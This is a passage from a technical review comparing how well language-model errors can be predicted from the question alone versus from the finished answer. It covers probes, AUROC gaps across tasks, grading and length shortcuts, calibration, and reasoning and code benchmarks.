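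The remainders could still contain non-linear information about length. That is unlikely to explain the result, because three more flexible models trained on length alone did no better than 0.657. But the adjustment doesn't address other shortcuts, such as a task's topic or the kind of algorithm it requires.

Simple baselines can predict errors well, and sometimes better than a probe. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME, a set of competition math problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 from prompt length and 0.91 from a linear probe. For majority-vote answers by the 7-billion-parameter version, word counts reached 0.84 and the probe 0.77. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logic problems. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every question-only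 probe in transfer tests.

Whether to remove such shortcuts depends on the purpose. A system that only needs accurate predictions can use prompt length, so its relevant score is 0.881. The adjusted score helps show whether hidden states offer anything beyond features that are easier to compute. The accuracy gap should be measured with both predictors adjusted or neither. Here, adjusting the question-only probe alone would have widened the gap by 0.039.

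Di Cicco's study is also a good example of nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of settings apart from the final test. The procedure has an outer and an inner loop:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks, about 89, as the test set.
2. On the other 355 or so, use five-fold cross-validation to compare 40 settings, made up of eight layers and five strengths of the penalty on large weights.
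3. Retrain the probe with the best setting on all 355 tasks and score it once on the test set.
4. Repeat with a new random split, 50 times in all, and average the scores.

The 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one particular probe. The procedure chose layer 30 most often, in 16 of the 50 splits. The choice made little difference in this study, since the eight layers' average cross-validation scores were all between 0.873 and 0.878. It would matter more with fewer tasks or more varied settings.

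The reported uncertainty of ±0.008 is for the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks, so more splits would shrink it without adding any new tasks. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives roughly ±0.03 for 444 tasks at this pass rate, which is a better guide to how much the result might change with a different set of similar tasks.

The labels may also let the probe succeed partly by predicting how long the answer will be. Di Cicco limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so a program that would have been correct but ran longer counts as a failure. Kirin's results on grade-school math problems show how much a token limit can matter. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that contained a readable final result were correct.

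### Shortcuts in the answer

Answer-level predictors also have shortcuts, some of which come from the grading. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how many words a response shares, in order, with the reference answer. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the response's words that match with the fraction of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Hartford", the response "Hartford" scores 1. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has one matching word out of six and scores 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29. Researchers often count a response as correct if it scores above 0.5, so this correct answer would get the label 0.

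*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that AUROC is biased when the grader's mistakes are correlated with the predictor's scores. Mistakes independent of the scores only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. The paper also compares seven graders using eight predictors, four models and four datasets. Response length alone was competitive with actual uncertainty-estimation methods when the graders used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when the graders were language models. The language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments of 450 responses.

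A grader that penalizes long responses can distort the accuracy gap, because an answer-level predictor can detect the length of the response, while a question-only predictor can only estimate it from the question. This gives the answer-level predictor an advantage that has nothing to do with correctness. Santilli and colleagues recommend a language model as grader, after checking it against human judgments. The grader should be a different model from any the predictor uses, because otherwise the two may make the same mistakes.

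Even when the labels are accurate, a predictor can rely on superficial features of the response. In the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, two leading language models graded the conclusions and agreed at least 99% of the time. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the response, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to detect without hidden states. These features are useful in a working system, but the accuracy gap between predicting before and after the answer would mostly reflect how easy it is to recognize an unfinished answer, so it would be a poor guide to the gap for a model that always writes complete answers.

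A fair comparison needs a clear rule for handling responses that don't attempt an answer. Bhandari and colleagues found that their models often asked for clarification on PopQA, whose questions can be ambiguous, and that their text matching counted these replies as errors. Orgad and colleagues leave out refusals because refusals are easy to classify as incorrect.

Including refusals can change the gap considerably. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 refusals. On the answers alone, the answer-level predictor has an AUROC of 0.85 and the question-only predictor 0.78, a gap of 0.07. Now count the refusals as errors, and suppose the answer-level predictor ranks all of them below every correct answer, while the question-only predictor orders 85% of those pairs correctly. The AUROCs become

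answer-level: (30 × 0.85 + 10 × 1.00)/40 ≈ 0.89

question-only: (30 × 0.78 + 10 × 0.85)/40 ≈ 0.80

and the gap is 0.09. Since a simple text rule can catch most refusals, the gap without them is usually more informative, but a paper should report how many it left out.

The position of the exact answer tokens can reveal the label to a probe if the correct answer was used to find them. Kirin describes making this kind of error in an earlier test on math problems. Kirin had cut each solution at the first appearance of the correct number to keep the answer out of the probe's input. Solutions that contained the number therefore tended to end earlier, so text length was related to the label.

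The safest approach is to have one model extract every answer, right or wrong, without seeing the correct one. When extraction fails, Orgad and colleagues drop the question so that the failure can't signal a wrong answer. That is reasonable for studying hidden states, but a deployed system must still score those responses. A fair comparison should also test the question-only predictor on this reduced set, because questions with a clear, extractable answer may be easier to predict.

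### Two tests beyond AUROC

Two predictors can rank answers equally well and still differ greatly in calibration. Xiao and colleagues tested P(True) and a correctness model on database queries written by Llama-3.1-8B. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.891 and the correctness model 0.901, but their average differences between predicted and actual accuracy were 0.352 and 0.028. The correctness model had learned how often Llama succeeds from training on correctness labels, which P(True) did not have. A fair comparison therefore calibrates both predictors on the same held-out questions before measuring calibration error. Xiao and colleagues set aside 5% of their data for calibration.

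The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but it should be compared with a baseline, because always predicting a low probability of success scores well when a model rarely succeeds. Kadavath and colleagues warn that their Brier scores on math word problems are somewhat misleading for this reason.

The other test is whether the early score still helps once the late one is known. Let u be the question-only score and v the answer-level score. On validation questions, fit

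p = σ(a + bu + cv)

and compare its AUROC on the test questions with that of v alone, again with a paired bootstrap. If the combination is better, the answer-level predictor has missed something that the question-only predictor found. A system that waits can use both scores, so the combination is then the better measure of what waiting gains.

Kirin ran a test like this with a probe that reads the start of a model's reasoning, so it predicts slightly later than a true question-only predictor would. The probe used the first 48 tokens on logic problems and the first 96 on math problems. The baseline used the length and token probabilities of the finished answers, the agreement among four samples, and some features of the question. The test measured the average error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more and more of them. Adding the early probe changed this average by 0.0004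 on both logic and math problems, and both intervals included zero. The early score therefore gave no measurable benefit for decisions that could wait until all four samples were finished.

The way the scores are combined can make this test invalid. Kirin had earlier compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simpler features. This left the simpler features with about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was in effect just the hidden-state probe. Combining two finished scores, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

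### A checklist for reading a paper's claim

- Do both scores come from the same model, questions, answers and labels? If not, their difference is not an accuracy gap.
- Is a positive case a correct greedy answer, a correct sample, or a question with a success rate above some threshold?
- Did both predictors have the same kind of classifier, the same amount of training data and an equally capable model behind them?
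- Did the researchers split the data by question, and choose layers and tokens without looking at the test questions?
- Is there an interval on the difference, and does it come from resampling questions or only from repeated splits of the same ones?
- How well do prompt length and question text predict the labels? How well do the length and format of the answer?
- Who or what graded the answers, and could a token limit have turned correct answers into failures?
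- How many refusals, unreadable answers and failed extractions did the researchers leave out, and did they leave them out for both predictors?
- If the measure is AUPRC or the Brier score, what would a predictor with no information score?
- Does the claim concern ranking or probabilities? A high AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

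## How much accuracy is lost by not waiting

Predicting errors after the model answers, rather than before, usually raises AUROC by 0.04 to 0.12 when both predictors are tested on the same answers. The gap is close to zero on some tasks and above 0.2 on others. Its size depends a lot on which part of the answer the late predictor reads and on how good the early predictor is.

### What each part of the answer adds

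Xiao and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, using correctness models that differ only in how much of the response they are given. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects, with free-form responses instead of a bare letter. Responses averaged 198 tokens across the models in the study, and some on math questions exceeded 1,000. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B then predicted which of Llama's responses to about 3,500 test questions were correct.

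| What the correctness model sees | AUROC, trained on Llama's answers | AUROC, trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The accuracy gap is 0.122 in the first column and 0.109 in the second.

A correctness model that sees only the question can learn which kinds of questions Llama tends to get right. If it also sees the letter Llama chose, it can use its own knowledge to check the answer. For example, if Llama picks New Haven as the capital of Connecticut, Qwen may recognize the error from its training. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version on eight models' answers without identifying which model gave each one. Its AUROC with the question and letter was 0.847, compared with 0.852 when the model's name was included. It seems to have relied mainly on the question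 and the answer, with little help from the model's name.

The last step adds the rest of the response. Xiao and colleagues attribute the resulting gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". Phrasing is probably only part of the explanation, because the responses also contain reasoning and Qwen may have detected mistakes in it. The letter alone provides about three fifths of the total gain (0.075 of 0.122).

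Training on eight models helped the question-only version most. Its AUROC rose by 0.046, more than a third of the original gap, without using any of Llama's answers to the test questions. Language models tend to get the same questions wrong, so other models' results help predict Llama's.

These correctness models read text and have no access to Llama's hidden states, so the gap may be larger than it would be for probes. The question-only version lacks whatever the hidden states contain about the coming answer, while the answer-level version can draw on a second model's knowledge. The scores in the table also come from a single pass through the training data. When Xiao and colleagues kept training the full-response version until it stopped improving, its AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894. They give no matching figure for the question-only version, so the gap after longer training is unknown.

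### The gap on ten tasks

Orgad and colleagues measured the gap with linear probes on the model's hidden states. They tested two 2024-era models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, on ten datasets. They used validation data to choose the best layer for each token position. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' AUROCs at the last prompt token and at the last exact answer token, with the largest average gap first. The final column gives the smallest and largest gap among all four models.

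| Task | Mistral, question | Mistral, exact answer | Llama, question | Llama, exact answer | Average gap | Range, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.215 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.155 | −0.04 to 0.17 |
| HotpotQA with source passages | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
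| Winogrande (common-sense choices) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.130 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Winobias (who does a pronoun refer to?) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.115 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Movie roles | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.080 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.075 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| HotpotQA without passages | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.050 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
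| Natural Questions with passages | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.020 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The gap averages 0.092 for Mistral and 0.114 for Llama over the ten tasks. The five tasks with the largest gaps all require the model to work something out from the prompt. On the tasks that mostly test recall of facts, the gap is 0.08 or less. This makes sense if the hidden state at the end of a trivia question already reflects whether the subject is familiar to the model, while a mistake in a calculation happens only once the model starts answering.

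On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the question-only AUROC was 0.17 lower for Mistral and 0.18 lower for Llama when the prompt included the source passages than when it didn't. The exact-answer AUROC was only 0.10 and 0.07 lower, so the gap between the two methods was wider with passages. With passages, success depends less on whether the model already knows the facts and more on whether it reads and combines them correctly, which may be harder to predict in advance. Passages alone don't produce a large gap, though, since Natural Questions has them too and is at the bottom of the table.

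The order is only a rough guide for other models. The gap was at least 0.10 for all four models on math, HotpotQA with passages, Winogrande and Winobias, but it was much less consistent on IMDB and NLI. On IMDB, it was 0.01 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.29 for the base Llama, whose question-only probe reached just 0.68. On NLI, the base Mistral's question-only probe scored higher than its exact-answer probe, at 0.88 against 0.84.

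Two features of the setup may enlarge some of these gaps. As noted earlier, the way Orgad and colleagues located the exact answers could leak some information about the label to the late probe. And on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the probe can identify the model's choice from the exact answer token. If a model is right more often when it answers "contradiction" than when it answers "neutral", the probe can improve its AUROC just by recognizing the word. A deployed system could use that advantage, but it is little evidence that the probe can tell a good inference from a bad one.

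### The late probe has to read the right token

Waiting for the answer helps much less if the probe reads the last generated token instead of the exact answer. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the exact answer. Waiting to read the last generated token would have used more computation and given a worse prediction than reading the end of the question.

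For that model, the last token did worse than the end of the question on five of the ten tasks and equally well on one. The largest drop in AUROC was on HotpotQA without passages, from 0.80 to 0.72. For Llama, the last token did better on eight tasks, including math, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82. Averaged over both models and all ten tasks, reading the last token instead of the end of the question raised AUROC by 0.01, and reading the exact answer raised it by 0.10.

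Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern across most of a response. A probe did well immediately after the prompt, got worse as the model wrote its opening words, and was most accurate at the exact answer. Its accuracy rose again near the end of the response, but not to that peak.

Yeom and colleagues observed something similar in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, when it answered 500 questions in complete sentences. At each token, they measured how much probability the model gave to words that could begin the correct answer. This measure predicted the response's correctness best at the token where the model stated its answer. It was no better than chance two or more tokens earlier, and it fell back to chance within a few tokens afterward. A working system couldn't use this measure, because calculating it requires the correct answer. But the result supports the finding that evidence about an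 error can be concentrated in a very small part of the response.

A predictor that reads every token does not need to find the right one. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a small transformer that reads the hidden states of the question and answer and learns how much weight to give each token. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its AUROC rose steadily as it read more of the answer, and was 0.049 higher with the complete response than with the first 5% of its tokens.

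### Semantic entropy before and after the answer

Kossen and colleagues found a much smaller difference with their semantic entropy probes. Probes at the last prompt token, before the model answers, did only slightly worse than probes at the end of short answers, which averaged about 15 characters. They also tested two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on answers of about 100 characters, and the probes again worked well at both positions.

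These results don't measure the accuracy gap, because the probes predicted semantic entropy rather than correctness. Semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question, so a probe that reads one answer gets only indirect evidence about the entropy.

The late probe also read the last token of the response. Reading that token gained little in most of the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, so a late probe at the exact answer might have done better, at least on the longer answers. The results still show that, before a model starts writing, its hidden states contain much of the information about how consistently it will answer. A system that only needs to find questions on which the model is unsure seems to gain little by waiting.

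### Newer models and stronger early predictors

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared detectors that use only the question with detectors that also use the answer. They tested both on four datasets and three models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Each detector was a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters, far more flexible than a linear probe. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC before and after adding the answer.

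| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.821 → 0.890 | 0.873 → 0.940 | 0.839 → 0.888 | 0.061 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.712 → 0.779 | 0.822 → 0.871 | 0.747 → 0.759 | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.833 → 0.884 | 0.830 → 0.860 | 0.040 |
| WebQuestions | 0.808 → 0.828 | 0.840 → 0.877 | 0.796 → 0.831 | 0.030 |

Using the answer improved prediction in all twelve cases, but by only 0.044 on average, less than half the average gain that Orgad and colleagues found. The choice of tasks explains part of the smaller gain, since three of the four datasets ask for short factual answers. A better question-only predictor probably explains some of the rest. On TriviaQA, the early detectors reached 0.82 to 0.87, while the linear probes of Orgad and colleagues reached 0.73 to 0.77 at the end of the question. The models and grading also differ, so this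 comparison is only suggestive.

Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination, which may make all the scores slightly too high. The MMLU-Pro results for Llama and Gemma are also less reliable because those models answered only 15% and 27% of the questions correctly.

An early predictor can also beat a late one of a different kind. The question-only detector had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in eleven of the twelve cases, although semantic entropy requires several complete answers. The detector was trained on thousands of labeled examples and semantic entropy used none, so this result is stronger evidence about the value of labels than about when to make the prediction.

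Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared question-only and answer-level detectors on five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B. The best question-only detector's AUROC was on average 4.3% lower than the best answer-level detector's on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and 6.6% lower on HotpotQA. These are relative differences, equivalent to very roughly 0.035 and 0.05 in AUROC. The loss in AUROC varied between models, from 0.005 to 0.108 on SQuAD and up to 0.139 on HotpotQA.

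They suggest that the gap grows as answers become longer and require more reasoning. The large gap on math fits this, but SQuAD and HotpotQA are weak evidence for it because both have short answers and their questions differ in many other ways.

Their results also show how much a weak question-only predictor can exaggerate the gap. Their standard baseline averages the hidden states of all the prompt tokens and applies a linear probe. An attention probe instead learns a weight for each token, so that informative words count for more. If hⱼ is the hidden state of token j and v is a learned vector, the weights and the combined hidden state are

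αⱼ = exp(v · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(v · hₖ)

h = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

and a logistic regression then scores h as usual. This raised the question-only AUROC by up to 0.231. Training on the error rate over ten sampled answers instead of one greedy label helped further. For Gemma-4-E2B on SQuAD, it raised the attention probe's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780, which is more than the average loss from not waiting.

The gaps are smallest for multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately. Yeom and colleagues found an average gain of 0.005 for instruction-tuned models after one generated token. For their four Qwen3.5 models, the change ranged from −0.011 to 0.021, which is about what chance would produce with 1,000 questions. Xiao and colleagues got a larger gain, 0.075, from the answer letter. Both predictors had access to the model's chosen option, but Yeom's probe had only the model's own hidden states, while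 Xiao's correctness model could compare the choice with a second model's knowledge. Access to the answer seems to help most when the predictor has some independent way to check it.

### Unfamiliar questions

All the gaps so far come from predictors trained and tested on the same kind of questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained detectors for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset and tested them on the others, using the same layer throughout. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 for question-only detectors and between 0.75 and 0.93 for answer-level detectors. Seeing the answer therefore seems to help about as much on a new dataset as on the kind of questions used for training.

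Switching to a new dataset can reduce a question-only predictor's accuracy as much as not waiting for the answer does. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained question-only probes on Gemma-3-4B and tested them on other datasets of the same general type. The average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 on medical questions and from 0.759 to 0.709 on reading comprehension. Results for individual pairs of medical datasets ranged from 0.378 to 0.808, but some test sets contained only eight errors, so the extremes are partly noise. Probes trained on one type of task and tested on the other were no better than guessing on average.

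Part of that loss was avoidable. Training on several datasets at once brought the AUROC on an unseen dataset to 0.627 for medical questions and 0.763 for reading comprehension. Jafar and colleagues then kept only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, which raised the scores to as much as 0.689 and 0.807. Choosing the 250 at random worked nearly as well (0.677 and 0.788), so most of the improvement came from giving the probes fewer numbers. The researchers didn't test an answer-level probe, which might have benefited from the same change.

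Answer-level predictors can transfer very well to new datasets when they have knowledge to check answers against. The correctness model that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' MMLU answers had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.895 for one trained on TriviaQA itself. The MMLU-trained model's probabilities were less reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.105, but recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced this to 0.031. Xiao and colleagues don't report the same test for a version that sees only the question.

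Waiting also lets a system use the probability that the model assigned to its complete answer, which needs no training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested several kinds of probe on unfamiliar data and, with one exception, none beat this score. A question-only system can't use it. The closest early substitute is the model's probability for its first token, which Seo and colleagues found to work better than a trained network on unfamiliar subjects. So the accuracy lost by not waiting could well be larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, although the only direct comparison, by Bhatnagar and colleagues, doesn't show this.

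### What the gap means in errors caught

A difference in AUROC is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to convert it into the number of errors a system would catch. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and the system can tolerate false alarms on 10% of the correct ones, or 70 answers. Suppose also that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

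AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

share of errors caught = Φ(d − 1.28)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The number 1.28 sets the threshold at which 10% of correct answers trigger an alarm.

The question-only correctness model has an AUROC of 0.735, which gives a d of 0.89. It catches Φ(−0.39) ≈ 0.35 of the errors, or 104 of the 300. With the full response, the AUROC is 0.857 and d is 1.51, so the system catches 177 errors (59%). With the chosen letter alone, it would catch 145. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

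| Comparison | AUROC, early and late | Errors caught early | Errors caught late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, trained on Llama's answers | 0.735, 0.857 | 104 | 177 |
| Xiao and colleagues, trained on eight models' answers | 0.781, 0.890 | 128 | 202 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, average of twelve cases | 0.810, 0.854 | 145 | 175 |
| Orgad and colleagues, Mistral on TriviaQA | 0.76, 0.85 | 117 | 172 |
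| Orgad and colleagues, Llama on math | 0.72, 0.95 | 97 | 256 |

Even the fairly small average gap that Bhatnagar and colleagues measured corresponds to catching 30 more of the 300 wrong answers by waiting. On math, waiting would more than double the number caught. But a late predictor with an AUROC of 0.857 still misses 123 of the 300.

The same gap in AUROC also means more additional errors caught when both predictors are good. Under these assumptions, raising the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60 catches 13 more errors, and raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 catches 39 more.

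Real scores rarely follow two bell curves, and predictors with the same AUROC can catch quite different numbers of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Anyone with a few hundred labeled answers can skip the formula, set each predictor's threshold to give the false-alarm rate they can accept, and count the errors it catches.

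## Reasoning, code and the first tokens of an answer

The largest gaps in the previous comparisons were on math, where seeing the answer raised AUROC by about 0.2 in the experiments of Orgad and colleagues. The models in those experiments wrote fairly short solutions. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the gap much larger, partly because many errors occur on questions the model almost never gets right, and a predictor can recognize some of those questions before the model answers.

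### Why long reasoning should widen the gap

A model usually can't answer a multi-step problem without working through it first. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct partway through its solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and asked for the final answer. The model got 1.5% right before any reasoning. After one step it could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers, and accuracy rose gradually with each further step. A predictor that sees only the question therefore has to anticipate computation the model hasn't done yet.

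Sampled runs can also diverge at each step. Suppose a model gets every step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake. On a one-step problem its success rate s is 0.95, and s(1 − s), the part of the Brier score that no question-only predictor can remove, is about 0.05. On a twelve-step problem s is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 and s(1 − s) is 0.248, almost the maximum of 0.25. A predictor that reads the finished solution can look for the faulty step.

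Real models correct some of their mistakes, so runs that diverge can converge again. Many errors also don't depend on the run. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions to hard math problems by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the models from various points in each solution and sampled eight or sixteen continuations. For more than half of the wrong solutions, at most about a tenth of the continuations succeeded from any point, including the beginning. A question-only predictor could in principle flag all of these errors. The rest depended on what happened during the run. In some, a single step made recovery almost impossible, and in others a new attempt could still have succeeded from every point tested. The researchers chose hard problems, so the share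 of errors that restarting rarely fixes is probably smaller in ordinary use.

### Early prediction at higher reasoning effort

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested question-only probes on GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. The probes predicted whether the majority vote of five answers would be correct. The linear probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's success rate on the MATH dataset rose from 0.866 to 0.914 to 0.920. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance.

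Results for individual datasets support this less clearly than the average does. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC, with the share of problems solved in parentheses.

| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 (87%) | 0.842 (91%) | 0.855 (92%) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 (90%) | 0.660 (93%) | 0.680 (94%) |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 (40%) | 0.600 (83%) | 0.375 (93%) |
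| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 (60%) | 0.735 (78%) | 0.691 (84%) |

The average covers only the first three rows, and about four fifths of its fall comes from AIME. At high effort, the model failed two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there is based on 56 pairs of one failed and one solved problem. The probe ordered 21 of them correctly. On MATH, the largest test set, extra reasoning did not change how well the probe performed. The best evidence for a real decline comes from AMC, a set of nearly 3,000 competition problems that the average leaves out, where the AUROC fell by 0.10.

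AIME also explains why a small neural network seemed to recover the lost accuracy, averaging 0.76 at high effort. The network ordered 48 of the 56 AIME pairs correctly, but it did worse than the linear probe on the other two datasets in the average, scoring 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that the information is still there in a non-linear form.

The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results, which suggest another explanation. A linear probe predicted this human difficulty about equally well at every effort level, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84. Its correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. At higher effort, the model solved more of the problems that people find hard, though it still wrote longer solutions to them. So the hidden state may still reflect how hard a problem looks,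 but apparent difficulty may become a poorer guide to whether the model will fail. Part of the fall in correlation could also be a ceiling effect, since more problems have success rates at or near 1.

A comparison of several 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models is consistent with this. The probe's AUROC on MATH was 0.84 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model and 0.74 for one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On GSM8K the figures were 0.78 and 0.64.

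Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe the models during or after generation, so although the early score fell on some datasets, their results can't show whether the accuracy gap widened. A late score might have fallen just as far. Some late scores are also poor for this model. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that token-level certainty was close to chance within a question.

### Code

Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass the tests for a LiveCodeBench programming problem. The word-frequency baseline is a linear model on the question's TF-IDF features.

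| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, three effort levels | 77% to 79% | 0.67 to 0.71 | about 0.65 |

Early prediction worked best for the weakest models. A model that solves one problem in seven probably succeeds only on the simplest kinds, which can often be recognized from their wording. The baseline's high scores fit this explanation. GPT-OSS fails on a smaller and perhaps less recognizable set of problems, and neither predictor did very well on this model. Higher reasoning effort made little difference to the predictors' performance, but it hardly raised the model's success rate either.

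Early prediction can still reach a high AUROC when the model's accuracy is middling. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.881 for a model that solved 40% of its LiveCodeBench tasks, although the label was whether a single program passed rather than whether one of five did.

This part of the study also has no answer-level score, so the size of the gap on code is unclear. It could be large in practice, because a system that has the finished program can run it against any available tests, while a predictor that sees only the question cannot.

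### The first token of a short answer

For short factual answers, much of the evidence about an error is available before the model has written anything. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities at each position in its answers to TriviaQA questions. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Entropy peaked at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's entropy alone predicted correctness nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 models, first-token entropy had an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85 on three sets of English questions.

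The model computes the first token's probabilities before it writes any of the answer, so their entropy is a question-only score. A system that relies on entropy therefore loses very little accuracy by not waiting for a short answer. Waiting may still help if the system uses the finished answer in another way, such as by giving it to a probe or to a second model with its own knowledge.

Sok and colleagues also tested how much depends on that first token by placing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and letting the model continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model, while random tokens lowered accuracy in all of them. Some of the corrections may reflect an easier question, since the cue gives away part of the answer. But the cue worked much more often when the model had nearly picked the right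 token itself. It corrected about two thirds of the errors where the model's first-token probabilities had ranked that token second to fifth, and less than a third where they had ranked it outside the top thousand.

The method requires the response to start with the answer, so Sok and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to encourage this. A reasoning model usually starts by restating the question or planning, so its uncertainty about the first word reflects how the response will begin much more than what it will conclude.

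### The same reasoning at the start and at the end

The most direct way to test the gap on reasoning is to probe the same solutions before the first token and after the last. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing Before Saying* for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using greedy decoding on three sets of math problems. For each model and dataset, they trained small neural networks as probes on 10,000 solutions, half of them correct, and tested them on 1,000 more. The table gives the share of solutions the probes classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

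| Problems | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 70.9% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

Waiting for the complete solution raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average, from 68.2% to 74.0%. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, these accuracies correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.82. The gap of 0.07 is no larger than on many short-answer tasks. This gap may be slightly underestimated, because the researchers picked the layer that worked best before generation and also used it at the later points.

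The biggest gain, for Mistral on AQuA, seems to come mostly from the wording of the solutions. The probe's accuracy rose from 67.4% with nine tenths of the solution to 80.2% at the end. A text classifier without access to hidden states also improved, from 60.1% to 71.8%. When Mistral's calculation didn't match any of the options, it often ended by suggesting that the question contained a mistake, which is an easily detected sign of a wrong answer.

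On AQuA, the probe's accuracy fell at first, from 60.0% with none of the solution to 51.5% with the first tenth for Llama, and from 64.7% to 54.4% for Mistral. Waiting for only the start of a solution can therefore give less accurate predictions than not waiting.

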